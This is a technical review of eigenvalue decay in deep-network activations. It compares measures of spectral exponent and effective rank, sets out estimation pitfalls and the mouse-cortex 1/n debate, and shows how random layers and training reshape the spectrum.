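# Eigenvalue decay in deep network activations and its links to robustness and generalization

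## Activation covariance, spectral exponents and effective rank

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a prediction by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer has hundreds or thousands of units, and each unit takes a numerical value, its activation, for a given input. A layer's activations for one input are therefore a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a set of inputs gives a cloud of points. The cloud usually spreads farther in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues of its covariance matrix measure the spread in each direction, and eigenvalue decay is the rate at which that spread shrinks from the longest direction to the shortest.

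Researchers became interested in this rate for two reasons. In 2019 neuroscientists reported an unusually regular eigenvalue decay in the visual cortex of mice, and machine-learning researchers then asked whether artificial networks with the same decay are harder to fool or more accurate on new data. Others wanted an easy way to judge a network from the spectrum of its activations, which can be computed without labelled data. Both groups use a small set of measures, but the same name can refer to different measures, so two papers can each correctly compute an "effective rank" of the same layer and get 180 and 787.

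### From activations to eigenvalues

Take a layer with N units and feed the network P inputs. Write the activations as a matrix A with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract from each column its mean, which gives the centred matrix Â. The activation covariance is then

C = (1/P) ÂᵀÂ,

an N × N matrix with the variance of each unit on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units off it. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, write the same object as an average over the whole input distribution, C = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ], where x is the vector of activations and μ its mean; any finite set of inputs gives only an estimate of it. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, leave out the factor 1/P. That rescales every eigenvalue equally and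 alters none of the measures below.

Projecting every centred activation vector onto a unit vector v gives one number per input, and the variance of these numbers is vᵀCv. The first eigenvector of C is the direction that maximizes this variance, and the first eigenvalue λ₁ is the variance along it. Each later eigenvector maximizes the variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This is the same as principal component analysis. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the units' variances, and their list from largest to smallest is the eigenspectrum.

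If two units each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, so 95% of the variance lies along the diagonal on which both units rise and fall together. Strictly speaking, the layer uses two directions, but for most purposes it uses about one. The measures in this field are meant to quantify how many directions a layer effectively uses.

This section covers only the spectrum of a layer's activations, which differs from the spectrum of its weights, though the same formulas apply to both. For example, *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses one version of a dimensionality measure for hidden activations and another for weight matrices.

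### The spectral exponent

In many layers, and in some brain recordings, the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank:

λ_n ≈ c · n^(−α).

Taking logarithms gives log λ_n = log c − α log n, a straight line with slope −α. Papers in this area therefore plot eigenspectra on log-log axes, where a power law appears as a straight stretch whose steepness is the spectral exponent α. Doubling the rank n halves the eigenvalue when α = 1, reduces it to a quarter when α = 2, and reduces it to about 71% when α = 0.5. A larger α means faster decay, so fewer directions account for most of the variance.

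Gerum and colleagues obtain α by fitting a least-squares line to log λ_n against log n and reversing the sign of the slope. They fit only the ranks between a lowest and a highest value, chosen to cover the straight part of the plot, so eigenvalues outside this window have no influence on α, however large they are. Suppose a layer has 1,000 eigenvalues, the nth equal to 1/n, and training multiplies the first by ten. A fit that starts at rank 10 gives α = 1 before and after, although the first direction's share of the variance rises from 13% to 61%.

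### Counting directions

The other measures reduce the spectrum to an effective number of dimensions. Del Giudice (2020) describes this as the number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the original set of correlated variables. The number need not be whole, and formulas for it differ in how they define equivalence.

The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i².

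The participation ratio equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding one tiny eigenvalue to such a spectrum raises the matrix rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio. The ratio can also be computed without finding the eigenvalues, since its numerator is the squared trace of C and its denominator is the trace of C², which equals the sum of the squared entries of C. However, because the eigenvalues are squared, the largest ones have most of the influence on the result. In the example above, where the first of the 1/n eigenvalues grew tenfold, the participation ratio drops from 34 to 2.7.

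The entropy-based effective rank comes from Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, a signal-processing paper of 2007. They wanted a version of matrix rank that varies smoothly, so that an optimizer could minimize it. Their recipe takes the singular values σ_k of a matrix, divides each by their sum to get proportions p_k, and exponentiates the Shannon entropy of the proportions:

erank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

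The entropy-based count ranges from 1, when only one singular value is nonzero, to the ordinary rank, which it reaches only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Rescaling or rotating the matrix doesn't change it. For the two correlated units above, with proportions 0.95 and 0.05, it is 1.22, while the participation ratio is 1.10. For the same eigenvalues, it is never below the participation ratio, because small eigenvalues have more weight in an entropy than in a sum of squares.

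The effective rank depends on which matrix it is computed from. Roy and Vetterli's definition accepts any matrix, and the literature uses at least two: the covariance C and the centred activation matrix Â. The singular values of C are its eigenvalues, while those of Â are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. Taking square roots flattens a spectrum that falls as n^(−α) to one that falls as n^(−α/2), which raises the effective rank, often by a lot. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) also use the singular values of activations, specifically the outputs of image networks, but they don't subtract the mean. They prefer the entropy-based rank to a count of nonzero singular values because rounding error alone can change that count drastically.

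The simplest measure of effective rank is the threshold rank, the smallest k for which the k largest singular values make up a fixed share of the sum of all singular values. Many researchers apply the same rule to eigenvalues, in which case the share is a fraction of the total variance. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a study of brain-computer interfaces, counts the components needed to explain 80% of the variance and reports the participation ratio as a check. The threshold rank depends on the chosen share, and when that share is close to 100%, it depends mostly on the tail of the spectrum.

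### The measures compared on one example

Let a layer have exactly 1,000 eigenvalues, λ_n = n^(−α), and let α be 0.5, 1 or 2.

| Measure | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 510 | 34 | 2.5 |
| Entropy-based rank of the eigenvalues | 787 | 180 | 5.1 |
| Entropy-based rank of the singular values of Â | 959 | 787 | 180 |
| Eigenvalues needed for 80% of the variance | 648 | 224 | 3 |
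| Singular values of Â needed for 99% of their sum | 987 | 981 | 928 |

All five definitions in the table put the three spectra in the same order, but their values differ widely. For α = 1, they range from 34 to 981. The bottom row barely changes across the three spectra, while the participation ratio falls by a factor of 200 from left to right. A claim that a method "raised the effective rank by 50%" therefore means little unless we know which definition it uses.

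Chun and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb from earlier work that if the participation ratio is k, the top k eigenvalues typically explain 70–80% of the variance. The rule barely holds here for α = 0.5, where the top 510 eigenvalues explain 71%, and it fails for α = 1, where the top 34 explain only 55%. The participation ratio is a poor guide to how much variance lies in the long tails of power laws near 1/n.

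Effective rank can also depend on layer width. Extending the 1/n spectrum from 1,000 eigenvalues to 10,000 raises the participation ratio from 34 to 58 and the entropy-based rank from 180 to about 740. With α = 2, the same extension leaves the participation ratio at 2.5. The sum of n^(−α) converges only when α exceeds 1, so for smaller or equal values the total variance keeps growing as the tail gets longer. A difference in effective rank between a narrow layer and a wide one can therefore reflect width alone. The number of inputs has a similar effect, since P inputs allow at most P − 1 nonzero eigenvalues after centring.

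The choice of whether to subtract the mean is easy to overlook, but it can outweigh the other choices. Suppose we add one unit to the α = 0.5 spectrum that has the same value for every input, with a square equal to the total variance of all the other units (a value of about 7.9). Centring removes this unit's contribution. Without centring, it adds one large eigenvalue, and the participation ratio falls from 510 to 4. The entropy-based rank of the singular values changes much less, from 959 to about 886. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, reports one entropy-based rank computed from the singular values of the raw activations and another computed from the squared singular values after centring and rescaling each unit to the same variance. Both are legitimate, but they measure different things, and a layer can score high on one and low on the other.

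### The 1/n spectrum in mouse visual cortex

In a 2019 *Nature* paper, neuroscientists recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images. They treated the neurons as the units of a layer and estimated the eigenspectrum of the responses. From roughly the tenth eigenvalue on, it followed a power law with α close to 1. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the neural spectrum was not simply inherited from it, because the decay persisted after the images were whitened to remove that structure. Nassar and colleagues summarize the interpretation as a conjecture that such a code balances expressivity and robustness. If the eigenvalues fall slowly, the population can represent fine differences between images along many directions, but a tiny change in an image may greatly change the response. The *Nature* paper includes a theorem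 linking slow decay to a loss of smoothness. If the eigenvalues fall fast, the response is stable but loses much of the detail. A spectrum near 1/n would then be close to the slowest decay that keeps the response smooth.

The 2019 measurement is now disputed. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) introduces new estimators for noisy recordings and finds that a broken power law describes mouse visual cortex better, with one exponent for the early eigenvalues and a steeper one for the late ones. If so, the code has substantially fewer dimensions than the 2019 result implied. This removes some of the motivation for the conjecture about artificial networks but does not refute it, since whether a 1/n spectrum helps a network does not depend on whether mice have one.

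### Attacks, training and probes

Most work testing the conjecture measures robustness with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that an attacker chooses to make the network err, but that are too small to alter what a person sees. These attacks usually cap the change to each pixel at a limit ε. Adversarial robustness is the network's accuracy under such an attack.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the budget in a single step. For an input x with label y, a network f with parameters θ and a loss function L, it computes

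x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y)).

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. Taking only the gradient's sign discards its magnitude, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε would raise the loss more.

Since the loss is not linear, many small steps usually do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a perturbation δ and repeats

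δ ← Proj(δ + η · ∇_δ L(f(x + δ; θ), y)),

where η is the step size and Proj cuts every entry of δ back into the range from −ε to ε. Nassar and colleagues and Gerum and colleagues both use 40 steps with η = 0.01. Both also print the update with the raw gradient, as here, whereas the standard form of the attack steps by the gradient's sign. The difference is not cosmetic. With raw gradients, a network whose loss is very flat around the input barely moves δ in 40 steps, and it can look robust because the attack never got going.

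The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network to classify perturbed inputs correctly. An attack such as PGD usually generates these inputs afresh against the network's current weights. Robustness is separate from generalization, which is accuracy on unperturbed inputs not used in training, so a given spectrum could improve one and worsen the other.

Much of the evidence on generalization comes from self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels. In the joint-embedding methods that Garrido and colleagues study, the network learns to give similar outputs for different versions of one image, for example two random crops. It could do this by giving every image the same output, so each method needs a way to keep the outputs spread out. If this partly fails, the outputs are confined to a few directions, which can be seen directly in the spectrum. To find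 out what such a network has learned, researchers freeze it and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its activations. The probe's accuracy measures how much of the label information a weighted sum of the units can recover.

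## How a spectral exponent is estimated, and how the estimate goes wrong

To estimate α, researchers choose a set of inputs and record one layer's activations for each. If the layer is convolutional, its output is a stack of grids called feature maps, which they either flatten into one long vector or average grid by grid (pooling). They then compute the eigenspectrum of the centred activations, pick a fit window, and get α from the slope of a regression of log λ_n on log n inside it.

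These steps are easy to code, but two careful groups can get very different exponents from the same layer by making different choices. Most of these choices would hardly matter if the spectrum followed a single power law exactly and the number of inputs were unlimited, but neither is true in practice.

### The fit window

The mouse result comes from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2019), which fits eigenvalue ranks 11 to 500. Studies of artificial networks have used quite different ranges. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) fits ranks 10 to 999 in image classifiers. *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Jiang, Zhou and Huang, 2020) fits only the first ten eigenvalues, in small networks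 trained on handwritten digits with a separate error signal at each layer. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) steers α during training and fits ranks 5 to 15. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) fits ranks 11 to 200.

The last column of the table shows the exponent estimated with each window on the same artificial spectrum, whose eigenvalues fall as n^(−0.5) up to rank 10 and as n^(−1.2) after that. The eigenvalues are exact, so any differences between the exponents come only from the choice of window.

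| Study | Activations behind the spectrum | Ranks | α for the artificial spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer and colleagues | About 10,000 mouse neurons, 2,800 images | 11–500 | 1.20 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 200 units per layer, 3,000 digit images | 1–10 | 0.50 |
| Nassar and colleagues | Network layers during training | 10 upward (a training penalty, not a fit) | – |
| Kong and colleagues | Network layers, 2,816 photographs | 10–999 | 1.20 |
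| Kostousov and colleagues | One network layer, one training batch at a time | 5–15 | 0.75 |
| Paquette and colleagues | Network layers, 50,000 small photographs | 11–200 | 1.20 |

The same spectrum can have an exponent well below 1 or well above it, depending on the window of ranks used for the fit. The windows used by Jiang and colleagues and by Paquette and colleagues don't overlap. Paquette and colleagues state that slopes depend on the window and that only comparisons within one window are meaningful, which rules out most comparisons of α between papers.

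Even within a window, high ranks dominate the fit, because ordinary regression weights every eigenvalue equally and high ranks are far more numerous on a logarithmic axis. Of the 990 ranks between 10 and 999, 900 are at or above 100, so a fit over that window mostly describes the last factor of ten. Kong and colleagues checked their result by refitting over ranks 1 to 1,000 and found the same ordering of their models, but this is a weak check because the two windows share 990 ranks. On the artificial spectrum, the wider window only changes α from 1.20 to 1.17. Averaging the eigenvalues within bins of exponentially growing width before fitting gives each factor of ten a similar weight.

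The theorem in the mouse paper concerns the limit of infinitely many neurons, and therefore how the eigenvalues fall at very high ranks. A fit to ranks 5 to 15 is weak evidence of how they fall there, even if it describes the layer's main directions well.

### A high R² is weak evidence

Papers often cite the R² of the regression, the share of the variance in log λ_n that the straight line accounts for, as evidence of a power law. The artificial spectrum has a sharp bend by construction, yet a fit over ranks 1 to 1,000 has an R² of 0.997, and a fit over ranks 5 to 15, with the bend in the middle of the window, has an R² of 0.95. Sorted eigenvalues can only decrease, and a smooth decreasing curve is always close to some straight line over a short range such as ranks 5 to 15, which span only a factor of three. If researchers choose the window because the plot looks straight there, as Kostousov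 and colleagues did, a high R² is close to guaranteed.

Some thresholds are also lenient. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025), a study of human visual cortex, accepts a power law when R² exceeds 0.6, and turns to effective rank, which assumes no particular distribution. Switching measures is sensible where the fit is poor, but a spectrum can curve considerably and still pass a threshold of 0.6.

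A better test is to plot the local exponent,

α_local(n) = −d log λ_n / d log n,

against rank. It is constant for a power law, jumps for a broken one, and drifts for a curved one. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, use this definition and derive up to four different exponents within a single spectrum of a simple network during training. Curvature can also be very slow. Paquette and colleagues prove that certain random layers preserve the exponent of their input up to a logarithmic factor. For an input exponent of 1.31, that factor is enough to bring the fitted value over ranks 11 to 200 down to between 1.06 and 1.17. For cubic activation functions, the local slope only approaches its theoretical form at ranks of 10⁹ to 10¹⁰, and no real layer has that many units.

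### Too few inputs make a flat spectrum slope

Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated units, each with a variance of 1. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance is 1, so the spectrum is flat and α is 0. If we estimate the covariance from 3,000 inputs, some combinations of units will by chance vary more in the sample than they truly do, and others less. The first eigenvector is the combination that varies most in the sample, and the last is the one that varies least, so the first sample eigenvalue is too large and the last is too small.

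The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the size of the effect. When N and P are both large and γ = N/P is at most 1, the sample eigenvalues have the density

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ), with λ± = (1 ± √γ)².

For γ = 1/3, the estimated eigenvalues of a layer with no decay run from about 0.18 to about 2.49, and when sorted and plotted they look like a decaying spectrum. A fit over ranks 11 to 200 gives α ≈ 0.16, and one over ranks 10 to 999 gives α ≈ 0.63 with an R² of 0.76. With 50,000 inputs, the range shrinks to 0.74–1.30, which is much closer to flat.

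P inputs give at most P − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so when there are fewer inputs than units, part of the spectrum is missing from the estimate. For example, with 10,000 uncorrelated units and 1,000 inputs, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the estimate has 999 eigenvalues between about 4.7 and 17.3 and 9,001 equal to zero. Paquette and colleagues avoid this cutoff by using 50,000 images and layers of at most 16,384 dimensions.

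Steep spectra are less biased at low ranks, where the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues are wide compared with the sampling error. The bias is mostly in the tail, so it most affects windows that extend to a large fraction of P. Kong and colleagues' window covers the first 999 of at most 2,815 nonzero eigenvalues. The bias need not reverse their comparison between networks, since all of them went through the same procedure, but it makes the absolute values of α hard to interpret.

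The best-developed correction so far is for the participation ratio. Chun and colleagues show that under mild assumptions the usual estimate from P inputs and Q recorded units follows

1/PR_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true,

where the true value refers to an unlimited population of units. If the recorded units are the whole population, as in a network layer, the 1/Q term drops out. For the flat layer above, 1/3,000 + 1/1,000 gives 750 instead of 1,000, and with 1,000 inputs it would give 500. The bias comes from the terms in the covariance sums where the same input appears twice, because an activation is correlated with itself. Their estimator averages only over distinct inputs, and over distinct units too when the recorded units are a sample. A version that corrects for inputs alone suits artificial networks. On the activations of a large language model, they found that the corrected estimate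 did not change with sample size.

This correction doesn't apply directly to α. One check is to repeat the fit with half the inputs. If α changes, the sample is too small for the fitting window.

### Class means and feature maps

A network trained to classify produces similar activations for inputs of the same class, so part of its activation covariance comes from the differences between class means. With K classes, this part has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, which can be far larger than the rest. Paquette and colleagues start their fitting window at rank 11 because their image dataset, CIFAR-10, has ten classes, whose means would otherwise dominate the fit.

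Jiang and colleagues did the reverse and fitted only the first ten dimensions, because these explain more than 95% of the variance and the spectrum drops steeply around the tenth, a drop they call a waterfall. They suggest that deep networks may capture fine details hierarchically. But the data have ten digit classes, and class means would produce a drop in about the same place. If that's the cause, their α mostly measures how unevenly the class means are spread, which is reasonable to study but has little to do with the tail of the spectrum.

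The problem is harder to avoid on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. Class means can occupy up to 999 directions, which is where Kong and colleagues' window ends. The class means matter little in early layers, which barely separate the classes, but can matter a lot in the last layers, so a change in α with depth may come partly from them.

Flattening and pooling also produce different spectra. A convolutional layer with 256 feature maps of 56 × 56 positions has 802,816 units when flattened and 256 when pooled. When an object moves across the image, many flattened units change while the pooled averages may stay almost the same, so pooling removes most of the variance that comes from position. Pooling also changes how well a given set of images samples the layer. The 2,816 images of Kong and colleagues would be eleven times the number of pooled units but only 0.35% of the number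 of flattened units. Both choices are valid, but the resulting values of α describe different clouds of points.

### Noisy neurons and the mouse reanalysis

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. If this noise is independent across neurons and equally strong in each, it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue. This barely changes the large eigenvalues but greatly inflates the small ones, so the tail levels off and the estimate of α is too low. Discarding the small components doesn't solve the problem because, as Bonner Lab's *Dealing with noisy data* (2023) points out, there is no fundamental reason for high-variance components to be signal and low-variance ones noise.

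Stringer and colleagues handled this noise with cross-validated PCA (cvPCA), which needs two presentations of each image. It finds the principal directions from one presentation, projects both presentations onto each direction, and averages the product of the two projections over images. Noise that is independent between presentations averages to zero, leaving the variance caused by the images.

An artificial network in its normal evaluation mode returns the same activations each time it receives the same input, so there is no trial noise to remove and plain PCA is enough. Kong and colleagues therefore used cvPCA for 166 macaque neurons and plain PCA for their networks. Plain PCA is not enough when the network is itself random, for example when dropout is switched on and disables units at random. Even for a deterministic network, having too few inputs biases the estimate, as in the flat-spectrum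 example, and cross-validation across repeats does not correct this.

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) found that cvPCA is also biased. Noise rotates the estimated directions away from those in which the signal varies most, so the early directions capture too little signal variance and the spectrum looks flatter than it is. The paper's alternative, MEME, avoids estimating directions. It estimates the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on over all eigenvalues, and searches for the spectrum whose averages match. The estimated averages are unbiased even with few stimuli and noisy responses, but the fitted spectrum depends on the family of curves that the researcher allows.

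They first tested both methods on simulated data with a known power law, matched to the seven original mouse recordings. cvPCA underestimated α whether or not the noise shared the signal's directions, and by more when it did not. MEME recovered the true value. On the real recordings, a single power law did not match the estimated averages, and a broken power law fitted better in all seven, even after allowing for its extra parameters. The exponent was about 0.5 over roughly the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 after that, the same values as in the artificial spectrum above.

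The fit window can't explain the disagreement with the 2019 result, because over ranks 11 to 500, which lie past the bend, Pospisil and Pillow get an average exponent of 1.20 and cvPCA gives 1.01. The remaining explanation is the estimator, and the simulations show a bias in the direction that would produce this gap. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universality in mouse and human visual cortex*, also found a steeper exponent, 1.19 ± 0.11, when they analysed the same mouse data with a different cross-validated method and exponentially widening bins. Because the data are the same, this is agreement between methods and not a replication. The same method gave 1.85 ± 0.11 for human brain scans, so there is little sign of a universal exponent.

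Whether the code has more or fewer dimensions than a 1/n spectrum depends on the measure. Pospisil and Pillow report a participation ratio 1.68 times higher than that of a 1/n spectrum, because the first ten eigenvalues are more equal. But 357 dimensions explain 75% of the variance, compared with 902 for a 1/n spectrum. The second result is consistent with the published version of their paper, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, which describes a lower-dimensional code.

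A tail exponent of 1.2 is compatible with a smooth code, since the 2019 theorem rules out only decay that is too slow. But the reanalysis undermines the claim that mouse cortex is exactly at the limit. It also affects comparisons with models. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which studies networks trained to predict mouse neurons, found larger exponents in the networks' hidden layers than the published mouse values and concluded that hidden activity is more concentrated in its leading dimensions. If the mouse value is 1.2 rather than 1, part of that gap comes from the estimator.

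### Other exponents with the same name

Some papers fit a power law to the density of eigenvalues instead of to their ranks. If λ_n = c·n^(−α), the number of eigenvalues larger than λ is (c/λ)^(1/α). Differentiating this count shows that the density falls as

λ^(−(1 + 1/α)).

A spectral exponent of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a density exponent of 3, a spectral exponent of 1 to a density exponent of 2, and a spectral exponent of 2 to a density exponent of 1.5. The density exponent falls as the spectral exponent rises, so a larger spectral exponent means faster decay with rank, but a larger density exponent means slower decay.

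The density convention is common in work on weight matrices, where authors often call the exponent α too. Converting the number doesn't make it a property of the activations. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the output covariance is

C_out = W C_in Wᵀ,

where C_in is the covariance of the input. If the input has equal variance in all directions and no correlations, C_out is proportional to WWᵀ, and the weights alone determine the spectrum. If W is orthogonal, it only rotates the input, and the output spectrum equals the input spectrum whatever its shape. Real layers are somewhere in between and apply a nonlinear function as well. Two networks with identical weight spectra can have quite different activation spectra, and the weight spectrum is the same for every dataset while the activation spectrum is not.

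### What a report of α should state

A usable report of α states the layer, whether the activations come from before or after the nonlinearity, and whether the authors flattened or pooled them. It gives the number of units after flattening or pooling and the number of inputs, and describes the inputs well enough to show how many classes they contain. It also states the estimator and the fit window, with a reason for the window that doesn't depend on the result.

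An estimated exponent needs a few checks, all of which take little compute. Authors can refit over windows that barely overlap the original, repeat the fit with half the inputs, and plot the local exponent against rank. They can also shuffle each unit's activations across inputs, independently of the other units, and run the same procedure again. Shuffling destroys the correlations, so any remaining decay comes from unequal variances among the units and from limited sampling. Error bars from repeated random subsets of images don't replace these checks, because they measure scatter, and a biased estimate can have very little scatter. If the local exponent goes from 0.5 to 1.2 across the spectrum, no single α describes the decay, and authors should report the plot instead.

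## How training shapes the spectrum

Even a carefully estimated exponent may have little to do with training. The covariance eigenvalues of photographs already fall roughly as a power law, and a layer of random weights preserves most of that decay. An exponent near 1 in a trained layer could therefore result from training or from the images.

### The spectrum of natural images

In a large collection of photographs, the covariance of two pixels depends on the distance and direction between them, but hardly at all on where in the image they lie. The eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are approximately waves of different spatial frequencies, and each eigenvalue is the average power of the images at one frequency. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) confirms on CIFAR-10 that different frequencies are close to uncorrelated, although the theorem behind this is exact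 only for infinitely large images.

A classical estimate is that the power of natural images falls with frequency f as 1/f². *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) explains how this leads to a 1/n spectrum. Image frequencies are two-dimensional, so the number below a limit F grows as F². The nth largest eigenvalue therefore corresponds to a frequency of about √n and is about 1/(√n)² = 1/n.

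Measured exponents are somewhat larger. In *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, Levi and Oz (2023) examined five image datasets, from handwritten digits to celebrity faces, and found that the eigenvalues in each follow a power law from about rank 10 onward, with exponents between 1 and 1.5. For CIFAR-10, Paquette and colleagues get 1.35 over ranks 11 to 200, which would correspond to power falling with spatial frequency f as about f^(−2.7).

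*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) points out that the decay comes from correlations between pixels, since individual pixels have similar variances across the image. When Levi and Oz added more and more random noise to a dataset of clothing pictures, the exponent fell smoothly from about 1.25 to 0.

### What a random layer does to the spectrum

Paquette and colleagues prove how much of this decay survives one layer with random weights. Their inputs x are Gaussian with covariance eigenvalues proportional to n^(−α), where α is greater than 1. The layer multiplies x by a matrix W of independent Gaussian weights and applies a polynomial f of degree p to each result. With high probability, the eigenvalues of the output are then, up to constant factors,

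λ_n ≈ (log^(p−1)(n + 1) / n)^α.

This holds for almost all ranks, with a looser bound for the last few. The exponent is still α. The nonlinearity adds only a logarithmic factor, which disappears for a linear layer (p = 1).

The case f(y) = y² shows where the logarithm comes from. Squaring a weighted sum of inputs gives a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so the layer is a random mixture of such products. The product of input directions i and j has a variance proportional to (ij)^(−α), so sorting the pairs by ij gives the spectrum. There are 236 pairs of different directions with ij at most 100, so the 236th output eigenvalue is about as large, relative to the first few, as the 100th input eigenvalue. In general, about X log X / 2 pairs have a product of at most X, which slows the decay by a logarithmic factor but doesn't change the exponent. Since there are far more pairs than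 single directions, a layer can also have many more units than inputs and still follow the power law to its last eigenvalues.

The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, the most common activation function, which sets negative values to zero. It also assumes Gaussian inputs, and real images aren't Gaussian. In simulations, neither limitation seems to matter much. The spectrum of a random ReLU layer decayed like n^(−α) over its leading eigenvalues, and replacing CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian data of the same covariance changed the spectrum by only a few percent. The condition α > 1 matters more, because for smaller exponents the total variance of the input grows with its dimension, and for some polynomial activations the output spectrum then breaks into steps. For example, a cubic layer with an input exponent of 0.5 has a run of large eigenvalues, a sudden drop at a rank equal to the input dimension,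 and then a second run.

### Random and trained networks on CIFAR-10

Paquette and colleagues also followed the CIFAR-10 spectrum through whole networks, before and after training. They used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next; a convolutional network; and ResNet-20, a convolutional network whose blocks add their input to their output. All exponents in the table come from ranks 11 to 200. The input's exponent over those ranks is 1.35.

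| Network | Random weights | Trained, flattest intermediate layer | Trained, last layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU MLP, four layers | 0.95 at the last layer | 0.89 | 1.53 | 58% |
| Convolutional network | 1.05–1.39, ending at 1.05 | 0.56 | 1.46 | 87% |
| ResNet-20 | 1.13–1.34 | 0.33 | 1.40 | 84% |

With random weights, the exponent depends on the architecture and on normalization. The MLP's exponent falls slightly at every layer, while ResNet-20's ends close to the input's value. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales the activations for each input to a common mean and variance, lowers the random MLP's exponent from 0.95 to 0.70. An untrained network can therefore have an exponent anywhere from 0.70 to 1.39 on the same images.

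Training flattened the spectrum in the middle layers of each network and steepened it in the last layers. The fits remained good everywhere, with an R² of at least 0.97. Both changes must come from learning. The logarithmic factor in the theorem only flattens a spectrum, so it can't explain the steeper last layers. It can't explain the exponent of 0.33 in ResNet-20 either, because in the simulations a single random layer lowered the fitted exponent by at most about a quarter, and the exponent in the random ResNet-20 stayed above 1.1 throughout.

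Random baselines need careful initialization. With PyTorch's default initialization, the signals in a tanh network shrink so much from layer to layer that tanh is almost linear over their range. The whole network is then nearly linear, so its exponents are of little use for studying the nonlinearity. Paquette and colleagues rescaled the weights of their random MLPs to prevent this.

### How learning changes the exponent in a linear network

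Nakamuta and Teramae work out the exact effect of learning in a network with two layers of weights and no activation function. The network learns to copy a "teacher", a fixed linear map from inputs to targets. The input variance along direction k is λ_k ∝ k^(−α). The teacher's strength along that direction, the squared size of its response to a unit input, is μ_k ∝ k^(−β). A larger β means the targets depend more heavily on the first few input directions. The hidden layer is infinitely wide, and the network trains by gradient descent in very small steps on unlimited data.

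The mechanism is easiest to see in a version where only the first layer learns. The kth eigenvalue of the hidden layer at time t is then

ρ_k(t) = σ_w² λ_k + (λ_k μ_k / c) · [1 − exp(−c λ_k t)]²,

where σ_w² is the variance of the initial first-layer weights and c is a constant that depends on the second layer and the scale of the output. The first term is the input spectrum as the random weights pass it on. The second is what learning adds.

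Before training, the second term is zero, so the local exponent is α. Early in training, the bracket is approximately c λ_k t. Its square contributes λ_k², so the learned term is proportional to λ_k³ μ_k and falls with exponent 3α + β. The spectrum becomes this steep because the network learns high-variance directions first. Once the network has learned a direction, the bracket is close to 1, so the learned term is proportional to λ_k μ_k and the exponent settles at α + β.

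Training can reach a different endpoint if the second layer also learns. The product of the two layers must match the teacher, whose response along direction k is √μ_k. When both layers grow far beyond their initial size, they contribute equally to this product, so the variance that learning adds to the first-layer weights is proportional to √μ_k instead of μ_k. The exponent is then α + β/2.

For α = 1 and β = 1, the exponent starts at 1, rises towards 4 and falls back to 2 or 1.5. The time needed to learn a direction is proportional to 1/λ_k, so the tenth direction takes about ten times as long as the first, and different parts of one spectrum can be at different stages at the same time. For example, suppose only the first layer learns and training will eventually multiply the variance along the first direction by about 10,000. After ten times the time needed to learn that direction, the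 formula gives a local exponent of 2.0 at rank 1, 3.6 at rank 30 and 1.0 at rank 1,000.

At high enough ranks the exponent is always α, because the learned term falls faster than the inherited one. In this model, learning never changes the far tail, the part of the spectrum that the mouse paper's smoothness theorem is about.

These changes to the spectrum require feature learning, in which the first-layer weights move far from their initial values. In the lazy regime, the output scale is so large that tiny weight changes are enough to fit the targets. The learned term then stays smaller than the inherited one in every direction, and the exponent stays near α no matter how long training lasts. Two networks could therefore fit the same targets equally well but have hidden-layer exponents of 1 and 2.

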